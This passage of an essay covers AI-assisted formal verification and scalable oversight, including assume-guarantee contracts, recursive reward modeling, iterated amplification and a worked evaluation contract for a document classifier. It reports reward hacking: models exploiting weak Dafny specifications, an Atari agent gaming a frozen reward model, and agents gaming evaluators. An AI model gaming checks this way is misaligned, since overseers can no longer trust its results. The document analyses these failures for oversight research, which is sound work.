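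Sun and colleagues also compared BMC-Agent with the same model checker working on whole programs. On 29 Linux drivers, each with a known error, the model checker found 10 of the errors alone and 18 under BMC-Agent's direction. Earlier experiments with automatically divided systems had rarely done so well. BMC-Agent can vary how it divides a program, because an agent decides, for each function, which of the functions it calls to replace with contracts and which to include in full. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had accepted 14 of the team's 42 proposed fixes.

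These figures mostly concern finding bugs. When BMC-Agent finds none, the result holds only for runs up to the chosen length. It also depends on the contracts of the functions the checker left out, each of which needs its own successful check.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, done with the formal methods company Theorem, to prove the absence of certain bugs. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries.

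A fuzz test contains most of a contract. It specifies which functions to call and how, and any crash counts as a failure. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no permitted input could make them fail. A test can try billions of inputs, but that is a tiny fraction of the possible inputs of up to 64 MB, whose number has more than 150 million digits.

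The proofs cover 239 test entry points in 123 libraries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports, they guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Written as a contract, this guarantee has four assumptions:

| Assumption | What someone who relies on the proof still has to check |
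|---|---|
| The processor behaves like a mathematical model of RISC-V, a processor design | Whether the model is accurate, and whether the program will run on such a processor |
| The operating system behaves like a model of Linux | Whether the real system handles memory and files in the same way |
| The input is smaller than 64 MB | Whether anything limits the size of the input |
| The program uses the library in the way the test does | Whether the application calls the same functions, with the same settings |

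The last assumption is easy to overlook. If a test opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof covers that sequence for every file within the size limit. The contract does not cover an application that closes the file and then tries to read it.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof for each instruction. That is too much for a person to read, but the proof checker Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody needs to read them if Rocq works and the contract is right.

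Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in the XML library libexpat. These findings are useful whether or not the assumptions hold, because the developers can confirm a bug directly.

A decompression library that always produced the wrong file would satisfy this guarantee, as long as the program exited normally. Proving that the output is correct requires a stronger contract. Claude separately proved such a contract for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, by showing that it follows the published standard.

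The RISC-V proof also doesn't apply to a library compiled for a laptop, because the compiled code consists of different instructions. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof for the more common x86 design. It covers a whole Linux process running one program, including the standard library code built into it. The proof removes one obstacle to similar proofs for software on ordinary computers. But it still assumes that its model of x86 is accurate, and Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

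### Thousands of lemmas, one theorem

Mathematicians divide proofs in a similar way. A theorem's conditions are its assumption, and its conclusion is its guarantee. Anyone who can show that the conditions hold may use the conclusion without reading the proof. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents used this structure to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

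Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Their final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and records which ones each proof needs. They used the graph to decide what to prove next. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files and gives each statement a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse the statement.

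This arrangement lets one agent build on a statement while another is still trying to prove it. That saves time but could lead to circular reasoning, so Prove2Me forbids cycles in its graph. Lean provides a second safeguard when it checks the finished work, because a proof may use only theorems that Lean has already accepted. The order of the theorems therefore prevents circularity, as the order of time steps does in McMillan's proof.

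The finished proof went through two final checks. The first was for extra axioms, which are statements a proof takes for granted. If an agent had left a lemma unproved, Lean would have listed an extra axiom. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so in assume-guarantee terms, no assumption remained to be discharged. A separate program then confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. This ruled out the possibility that the agents had proved a subtly different theorem.

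Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a community effort to formalise the same theorem, said that the proof had "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". A proof about software also needs assumptions about processors, operating systems and users, which no proof checker can confirm.

### The specification objection

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up when it writes a proof, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. This is a strong reason to trust the proofs, but a proof can pass the checker even if the statement it proves is not the one people wanted.

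Tan trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. For example, if the postcondition for a sorting task requires only that the output be in order, a program can satisfy it by always returning an empty list. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let models respond to the verifier's feedback, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller gain that better reflects the models' ability to solve the problems.

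A proof can also be about the wrong object. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how a developer at Anthropic asked Claude to translate a software kit into Lean and look for faults, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but deny that it shows the code is correct. The proofs are about Claude's translation, so if it leaves out a detail that causes an error, the proof will succeed and the error will remain in the code.

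Even a correct proof about the real code covers only that code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes testing a version of zlib that had been formally verified in Lean. jmason (2026), in a post of the same title, quotes the result that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. The tests did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proof was correct, but it depended on a false assumption about the runtime.

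For such reasons, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Keles argues that anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program, but a reader who wants to trust a proof has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. Reviewers used to do this for a few famous projects over many years, and they still found bugs. They can't give the same attention to the large number of proofs that language models now produce.

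One reply is that a specification is usually much shorter than the code or the proof. The guarantee for the 123 libraries fits in a sentence. Writing it precisely still takes skill, but far less work than writing 180 million lines of proof by hand. Engineers can also take the specification from a source that people have already examined for other reasons, such as a fuzz test, a published standard or Mathlib's statement of a theorem. They can also reduce how much a reader has to trust. Keles agrees that proofs about compiled code do this by leaving out the compiler and the details of each programming language, but points out that the models of the processor and Linux remain large.

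The best reply is that composition exposes many errors in the contracts between components. If digitSum's postcondition is false, the check on digitSum fails. If the postcondition is too weak, the check on the next function fails. If digitSum's precondition is impossible, no caller that actually runs can meet it. So a person doesn't have to read every internal contract, provided that the checks extend up to a claim about the whole system. They still need to read the guarantee for the whole system, the assumptions about the outside world and the definitions that both use. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this meant reading one statement and its definitions instead of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

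The reply is weaker when nobody can state the outer guarantee exactly. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can specify precisely what an engine should do, but whether a seat is good depends on general guidelines, drivers' requests and taste. A proof could therefore establish some of the seat's properties, but not that it is good.

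## 2018 to 2026: AI-assisted evaluation that splits a judgment into parts

A good novel, research paper or plan for a city's buses is as hard to specify exactly as a good car seat, and takes much longer to judge. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed splitting such judgments into parts small enough for a person to handle with AI help.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from a method for tasks that people can judge directly. A person rates what an AI agent does, a separate reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. For harder tasks, they propose repeating the procedure:

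1. Train agent A1 on a task whose results a person can judge unaided.
2. Let A1 help the person judge the results of a harder task, and use those judgments to train agent A2.
3. Continue in the same way, with each agent helping to judge the next.

One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A person judges the novel from these reports. The other agents also learned their jobs through reward modeling, and each job is easier than writing a novel.

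The person in this scheme assumes that the helpers' reports are accurate and together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues discuss both assumptions without discharging them. They warn that the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. For example, if no helper checks whether the plot comes from another book, training does not discourage copying. They suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and another look for omissions, but the person then relies on the second agent to find them.

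They also leave open whether small errors by one agent cause larger errors in the next. They argue that if someone could bound this growth, induction could show that the whole series of agents behaves as intended. The series has the well-founded order that induction needs, but a proof of the step from one agent to the next is missing.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, apply a similar idea to answering questions. A person receives a question, thinks of useful subquestions, sends each one to a copy of a model X, and combines the answers. X then trains to give the team's answer by itself, which makes the next team stronger. X starts by answering at random, so it first learns the questions that the person can answer alone, then slightly harder ones, and so on. (In debate, a related proposal, two AI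 systems argue for opposing answers, and the debaters themselves answer the subquestions.)

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and X had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. To answer for 20 moves, the program queries X for the item's position after 10, then for where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. Questions about a single move automatically receive the correct answer.

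The answer for 20 moves assumes that X is right about 10, and so on down to single moves, where the assumption certainly holds. In between, X is right only most of the time. Accuracy fell slightly with each level because each correct answer needs several correct answers from the level below. In all five problems, the program could also return a question mark when X's answers were inconsistent, which catches some false assumptions while the system is running.

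X learned the five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show people can usefully split realistic questions.

### A novel in 200 pieces

OpenAI tried splitting on a realistic task three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, without requiring its judges to read them. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words each, and the model summarised every passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. These two steps repeated until one summary was left, usually after three rounds of joining.

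People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. A judge saw only the text the model had received at that point in the tree, which was a passage or a group of summaries, along with some summaries of earlier parts. Above the lowest level, judges therefore treated the model's own summaries as the truth. This saved a lot of time, because a person took more than 13 hours to read and summarise a book, over 50 times as long as a single subtask took. But nobody discharged the assumption that the lower summaries were accurate. Wu and colleagues would have liked judges to consult the book when a summary was confusing, but the model could read only short texts, and the change would have complicated the work.

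In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than scores for any of the subtasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. The scores also measure different things, since a whole-book score compares the summary with the book, while a subtask score compares it with the text the model was given.

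Some of the errors would have been invisible to every judge in the tree. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. A judge who reads the same passage has no reason to object, and the judge one level up sees only the summary.

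Wu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an author builds up love or resentment through small details across many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but the feeling is a main theme of the book. Every chapter summary could be accurate and well chosen while the book summary leaves out that theme. As with digitSum, each part meets its contract, but the contracts are too weak to support the conclusion.

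The research organisation Ought (2020) had met the same difficulty with arguments about film reviews. One expert read a review and made a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Judges of the top step estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, while other judges checked the subclaims against the quotations. The claim passed only if every step did. This is close to an assume-guarantee proof, because the top-step judges worked from an explicit assumption that other judges had to discharge.

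With subclaims, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Judges who saw only the claim reached 55%. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results, and other choices gave the full method between 55% and 67%. Several false claims could pass because the evidence against them was elsewhere in the review. For example, the claim that a film featured high-school activists was supported by quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats". The review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, but no short quotation made their ages clear.

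### Accuracy of the parts and of the whole

More recent experiments measure how errors in individual judgments affect the final judgment. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks in desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet. People judged 120 attempts, and so did two automatic evaluators using the same checklists. One evaluator was a language model that looked at screenshots, and the other was a set of programs that read the software's internal state.

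| Evaluator | Agreement with people on checklist items | Agreement with people on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92.2% | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Coded checks | 97.3% | 113 of 120 (94.2%) |

The language model disagreed with people on 7.8% of items but 20.8% of tasks. A task succeeds only if every item does, so misjudging one item can reverse the verdict on the whole task. Some mistakes are also nearly invisible in a screenshot, such as typing two values into one cell instead of two adjacent cells. The coded checks also had faults at first, and repairing them raised their agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

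Splitting can improve accuracy when the evaluator averages the parts instead of requiring all of them to pass. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model answers three questions about a coding agent's work: whether it meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs contain signs of failure. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and averaging the three gave 78.3%. A majority vote among three judges who were each right 76% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about 85% of the time, so the three answers probably share many of their errors.

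Training can make single judgments much better. In *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), it raised a model's agreement with people from 67% to 94% on 200 yes-or-no questions about generated images. That figure doesn't show whether the questions cover everything that matters about an image, or whether anyone combines the answers correctly.

Combining the partial results can be the hardest step. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, split decisions about value-added tax among language-model workers. There were 49 errors when a single agent did everything, 34 under each of two intermediate divisions, and 46 under the finest division. In 39 of those 46 cases, all the earlier subtasks were correct, so checking each of them would have found nothing wrong. The error first appeared in the last step, where one worker had to reconcile all the results.

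When an early result is wrong but plausible, later steps tend to build on it. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), the average spread of such errors rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as chains of subtasks grew from three steps to seven. Tool failures did not spread, presumably because the next step could detect them.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of hierarchy, in which people judge other people's judgments. At the first level, a person reads two answers to a question, criticises them and gives an answer. At the next, someone reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and so on. The experiment used 32 people and 64 multiple-choice questions per subject. Since a third-level critique takes about as much total work as seven separate answers, Wen and colleagues compared it with majority votes that took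 the same amount of work.

| Level | Mathematics, one person | Mathematics, vote | English reading, one person | English reading, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% | 49.1% | 57.0% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Third-level critique | 93.8% | 93.8% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

The first column overstates the benefit, because much of the rise comes from the extra work. Compared with the best vote, the third level gained 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.9 in English, or two or three questions out of 64. When people judged answers and critiques written by AI, the third level did worse than the second in three of the four tests.

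### Success criteria written in advance

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SERA, that is closer to a contract. A single language model splits a task and passes the subtasks to copies of itself. Before a copy starts work, its parent writes a list of weighted success criteria, which it cannot change later to suit the result. Another copy then scores the finished work. An incomplete subtask gets 0. Otherwise, the total is the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, so scores of 1 and 0.5 on criteria weighted 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.8.

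An untrained model's criteria poorly predicted real success, so Lyu and colleagues trained the model to write criteria that scored verified successes above verified failures on the same subtask. With this training and a separate reward for splitting tasks usefully, SERA beat earlier recursive agents by averages of 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points on two benchmarks.

These criteria specify what a copy must deliver but not what it may assume about the rest of the task, so they are a guarantee without an assumption. Lyu and colleagues also point out that scoring each subtask doesn't show whether the parent chose the right subtasks.

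A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no work that applies assume-guarantee contracts to an evaluation tree, where the components are evaluators and each must guarantee that its verdict is right. The nearest work applies such contracts to systems that act. The contracts of Xiao et al. and Bensalem et al. restrict what an agent does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines proven guarantees about the tools that agents use. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) gives each subtask of a team a minimum probability of success, and lets engineers combine two contracts only if they cover different events.

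### Which way the assumptions run

The conditions for such a tree to be sound depend on which evaluators rely on which others. In the simplest trees, each evaluator relies only on the subtasks below it. Height in the tree then gives a well-founded order, and the rule with one assumption is enough. Each subtask's guarantee must imply whatever the evaluator above assumes about it, and the assumptions at the bottom must be true. The guarantees must also be strong enough to support the final verdict, a condition that the summaries that missed a book's theme did not meet.

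The additive bound is also needed when evaluators are right only most of the time. Wu and colleagues' tree has more than 220 nodes for an average book, so keeping the sum of the nodes' failure rates below 5% would require each node to fail only about 0.02% of the time.

An evaluator may also rely on other evaluators at the same level. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions and cancels a cheap, little-used tool. The cancellation closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool needs. The decision to cancel the first tool assumed that no remaining tool depended on it, and the decision to keep the second assumed that its connections would survive. A parent can discharge such assumptions only if each subtask lists them.

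Once the assumptions are explicit, they need an order. The book summaries had one, because each passage relied only on summaries of earlier passages. That order works less well for a mystery novel, where the ending may show that an early detail was important. If early and late summaries relied on each other in a single pass, the reasoning would be circular. A second pass would avoid this if each new summary relied only on summaries from the first.

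Some sibling subtasks have no such order. The two evaluators who checked a program's login and encryption code, for example, each assumed that the other part was safe. One of them could reach a verdict without the assumption. Otherwise, both could restate their claims as safety properties of the running program: each part behaves correctly at every step if the other has behaved correctly at all earlier steps. The first-failure argument then shows that neither part fails. This argument doesn't apply to a verdict such as "this chapter is convincing if the previous one is, and vice versa", because the verdict doesn't describe a process with steps.

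The most difficult assumptions are those that the evaluator of a subtask makes about the plan or the model under evaluation. The evaluator may accept the plan's claim that a module handles no personal data, and so not check that module. Or it may rely on the model's own account of what the model did. If the final verdict is supposed to show that the plan or the model is trustworthy, the evaluator has assumed the conclusion. Soundness requires evidence for these assumptions from a source that doesn't depend on the verdict.

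Relying on an earlier version of the model doesn't by itself prove that X is right. In one of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems, X has to name the first stop on the shortest route between two points. The program gets a candidate by asking X the same question, compares it with another candidate, and keeps the one that seems better. Each version of X thus relies on an earlier one, so the order is well founded. But the first version answers at random, so an induction has no valid starting point. The experiments showed that the method can still improve X.

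SERA has a similar problem, because the same model does the work and writes the criteria. Setting the criteria in advance stops the parent from fitting them to a particular result, but over many tasks the model could still learn to write criteria that its own work will satisfy. Lyu and colleagues therefore train the criteria against verified outcomes from outside the model.

### Differences from formal verification

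Even a tree with the right order lacks some things that a formal proof has. Dafny can determine whether one function's postcondition implies the next one's precondition, but nobody can calculate whether "the summary is accurate" implies "the summary contains what the next reader needs". Two evaluators may also understand "private" differently. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that oversight proposals usually assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. Some subtasks will still be hard to judge, such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper treats how far this is true of alignment research as an open question.

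Adding levels to an evaluation does not determine what its judgments are based on. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reviewed 17 papers on layered verification, 11 of them only from their abstracts. It points out that evaluators can divide a task just as finely whether they check the pieces against known facts or rely only on a language model's judgment.

Evaluators may also share blind spots. The additive bound still holds, but one evaluator is then a poor check on another, like Ariane 5's backup unit. Wen and colleagues tested AI critics on questions that the same model often got wrong:

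| Answers the critic received | Correct critiques, Qwen2.5 14B | Correct critiques, Gemma2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 64.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 42.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 13.6% |

Adding levels of critics didn't help. When given two wrong inputs, third-level critics were right 1.3% and 2.7% of the time. Questions that produce two wrong answers are likely to be the hardest, and these models are small and old, so current models may do better. But a critic that makes the same mistakes as the model it judges will tend to confirm them.

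Giving several people the same AI-written analysis may have a similar effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One rated paper is weak evidence, but the four ratings were not independent because they were all based on the same critique.

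Unlike a microchip, an AI agent that trains on an evaluator's verdicts changes in response to the test it has to pass. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The predicted score kept rising while the agent's actual score collapsed.

An evaluator's error rate on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence of its error rate on work produced to win its approval. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each bad solution, an agent that submits 100 different bad solutions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and training will then reward whatever made it succeed. A useful contract would have to cover every solution the agent might find, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues' rule covers every strategy of the environment. Leike and colleagues recommend that people keep giving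 feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model can learn about new tricks, but people can correct the reward model only for tricks they notice.

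## Writing the contract for one subtask: a worked evaluation

The contracts below apply the theory to an invented example. The order of the subtasks and the sum of the failure rates follow from the earlier theorems. The layout of the contracts, the figures in the example and the verdict for a failed assumption are design choices. The evidence about real data comes from the cited sources.

A company has built a classifier that sorts scanned pages into types, such as letters, invoices and forms. In its report, the company claims that the classifier misclassifies under 2% of new pages, meaning pages that are neither in the training data nor near copies of pages in it. The company tested the classifier on 10,000 pages, each labeled with its type. The classifier's answer differed from the label on 120 pages, or 1.2%.

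The judgment splits into four subtasks, each with its own evaluator, which may be a person or a model:

- **Overlap** checks that the test pages are separate from the training data.
- **Labels** checks that the labels are correct.
- **Rate** checks the error rate.
- **Final** decides whether the claim follows.

The case resembles a real one. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines the standard test for this task, a collection of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%, which is also an error rate of 1.2%. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted the claim, but about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, and 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near duplicate in the training data.

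### Working backwards from the claim

The safest approach is to start with what the claim requires and work back to what each evaluator must deliver, because a contract written for one component alone tends to leave out what neighbouring components require.

Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, measured the effect of this omission on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. They changed only the controller, which sets the robot's speed and direction. The other components depend on how the controller behaves. For example, the camera system locates the worker accurately only if the robot turns slowly.

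One version of the controller's requirement covered only the mission. The other, which Damera and colleagues derived with the quotient operation, also included the neighbouring components' assumptions and allowed for their permitted errors. Of 384 controller designs, 112 met the mission-only requirement, but 88 of these broke the requirements for the whole robot when its other components were at the limits of their contracts. Twelve designs met the fuller requirement, and all were safe. That requirement was stricter than necessary, since 24 of the designs that met the mission-only requirement were safe.

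The calculation for the classifier starts with the errors a test misses. If a test label is wrong and the classifier gives the same wrong answer, the test counts it as correct. This happens often when the training labels contain the same mistakes. On the test pages whose labels Larson and Leach corrected, the model LayoutLMv3 gave the original, wrong label 75.8% of the time.

The number of true errors is therefore at most the 120 disagreements plus the number of wrong labels. If at most 0.3% of the labels, or 30, are wrong, the classifier made at most 150 errors. Suppose also that up to 1% of the test pages, or 100, are copies of training pages, and that the classifier got all of those right. Its error rate on the other 9,900 pages is then at most 150/9,900, or 1.52%.

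That leaves room for chance. If the classifier's true error rate on new pages were 2%, the probability of 150 or fewer errors in a random sample of 9,900 would be less than 0.1%. So the claim depends on the other evaluators finding few copies, few wrong labels and a correct calculation.

### The four contracts

Each evaluator returns "established", "refuted" or "not established". In contract theory, an evaluator doesn't have to meet its guarantee if its assumptions fail, so it could return any answer, even "established". These contracts also require an evaluator to return "not established" if it cannot confirm its assumptions. It returns "refuted" only if it has evidence that its guarantee is false.

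A failed assumption removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that the claim is false. LayoutLMv3 was 94.8% accurate on the original tobacco test and 93.0% accurate on the pages with no detected duplicate in the training data. After Larson and Leach had also corrected the labels, erased some misleading marks and retrained the model, it reached 96.5%. The duplicates had raised its score and the wrong labels had lowered it, so knowing that both faults existed was not enough to tell whether the original score was too high or too low.

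| Overlap | Are the test pages new? |
|---|---|
| Receives | The test pages, the training archive, a definition of "near copy" with examples, and the wording of the claim |
| Assumes | The archive contains every page used in training. (An engineer discharges this by comparing it with the training log.) |
| Guarantees | At most 1% of the test pages are exact or near copies of training pages. |
| Records | The search method, the share of known copies it misses, and the closest matches with a reason for each decision |
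| Returns if the assumption fails | "Not established", with a list of what is missing from the archive |

The definition of "near copy" depends on the task. Larson and Leach count two different orders on the same printed form as near duplicates, because a page's type depends largely on its layout. Their search finds the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then compares the images and the text. On pairs they judged by hand, it produced no false matches but missed about one true match in six, so an evaluator that relies on such a search has to allow for missed copies.

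| Labels | Are the labels correct? |
|---|---|
| Receives | The test pages, their labels and written criteria for each type, but not the classifier's answers |
| Assumes | The criteria describe the page types that the claim is about. (The person who commissioned the evaluation confirms this.) |
| Guarantees | At most 0.3% of the labels are wrong under the criteria. |
| Records | How the evaluator drew its sample, its decision and reason for each page, and every page it was unsure about |
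| Returns if the assumption fails | "Not established", with the criteria in dispute |

Labels must draw its sample at random. Wrong labels are easiest to find among the 120 disagreements, but the ones that hide errors are among the other 9,880 pages, so a sample of disagreements alone would miss them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test about long documents, has this limitation because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong according to the answer key. The paper acknowledges that the overall error rate therefore remains unmeasured.

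Another shortcut is to train a model on the labels and flag those that differ from its predictions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used this method to select suspicious labels, which people then checked. Larson and Leach point out that the method works only if wrong labels are rare. If the wrong labels follow a pattern, the model learns it and predicts the same wrong labels with high confidence, so they aren't flagged.

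| Rate | Is the error rate right? |
|---|---|
| Receives | The classifier's answers, the labels, the scoring program, and the verdicts of Overlap and Labels |
| Assumes | At most 1% of the pages are copies. (Overlap) |
| | At most 0.3% of the labels are wrong. (Labels) |
| | The answers come from the version of the classifier named in the claim. (The release log) |
| Guarantees | The error rate on the new pages in the test is at most 1.52%. |
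| Records | The exact files and program used, the count of 120 and the calculation |
| Returns if an assumption fails | "Not established", with the assumption that failed |

| Final | Does the claim follow? |
|---|---|
| Receives | The other three verdicts and their records, and the wording of the claim |
| Assumes | The error rate on the new pages in the test is at most 1.52%. (Rate) |
| | The test pages are a random sample of the pages the company receives. (The mailroom's record of how it chose them) |
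| Guarantees | The classifier errs on under 2% of the new pages that the company receives. |
| Records | The calculation, and what discharged each assumption in the tree |
| Returns if an assumption fails | "Not established", with the assumption that failed |

Final's guarantee covers only pages this company receives, because a classifier may depend on clues that other pages lack. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of the tobacco pages. Larson and Leach found that a program given only these codes could name the type of page 69% of the time. When they erased the codes from the test pages, one published model's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. None of the first three subtasks would detect this dependence on the codes.

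Every assumption in these contracts follows from an earlier evaluator's guarantee or from a record outside the evaluation. The claim is therefore true, by the rule with one assumption, if all four evaluators keep their contracts and the outside records are right.

### Three faults between the contracts

Small changes to these contracts can break that argument, even though every evaluator still passes a check of its own work.

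**Two evaluators rely on each other.** Suppose Overlap saves time by using a provenance table, which lists the source of each test page, and clears any page whose listed source is outside the training archive. Labels is responsible for the table, but it inspects only pages that Overlap has cleared, and it treats the clearance as proof that the listed source is right.

Suppose someone copied 500 pages from the training archive into the test and listed them in the table as new mail. Overlap clears the pages because of the table, and Labels accepts the table because Overlap cleared the pages. Both satisfy their contracts, because both assumptions are false. The first-failure argument doesn't apply here, because these verdicts are about fixed files.

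There are two repairs. Labels can go first and check the table against the mailroom's log for every page, without using Overlap's results. Or Overlap can ignore the table and compare the pages directly with the archive, as in the contract above. Labels can then safely check only the cleared pages, as long as Rate counts the same pages.

**The guarantee is weaker than the assumption.** Suppose Overlap guarantees that the test contains no exact copies, but Rate assumes that it contains almost no near copies. This gap is easy to miss if both contracts use the word "duplicate". If 3,000 test pages were near copies and the classifier got them all right, up to 150 errors could fall on the 7,000 new pages. That would be an error rate of 2.1% on new pages, so the claim could be false even though Overlap's guarantee was true.

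Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found this gap in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs. Its 10,000 test images included no exact duplicates of training images, but 286 were near duplicates or very similar. One model misclassified 5.3% of all the test images but none of those 286. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error rates of six models rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points.

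Even "near duplicate" is ambiguous, so Overlap's contract includes a definition and examples. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) applied a stricter standard to the same test and counted about 800.

The gap can be much wider for language models. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, searched their training data for short runs of text that also occur in test questions. Most of the matches they removed were nearly exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They tried several developers' removal methods on the pairs they found, and none removed more than 6.5%. In one experiment, adding such items to the training data at about their natural frequency, 4 in 10,000, raised scores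 on other questions in the same test by 10 to 11 points. "No matching text" therefore doesn't discharge the assumption that a model has never seen the problem. The fix is to write the guarantee in the terms the next evaluator needs, then search with a method that can support it.

**An assumption never holds.** Suppose Labels assumes that every test page fits exactly one type. A large collection of mail will nearly always include a handwritten letter, which fits both "handwritten" and "letter". The assumption then fails in every evaluation, which makes the contract vacuous. Labels could approve everything without looking, and an auditor would never find a breach.

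In the tobacco collection, 5.2% of pages fit no type and 1.5% fit more than one. Larson and Leach wrote rules for many of the overlaps, such as giving "handwritten" priority over "letter". With such rules, Labels no longer needs the assumption. It can count any page that still has no single correct type as a wrong label, or remove it from the test before anyone calculates the rate.

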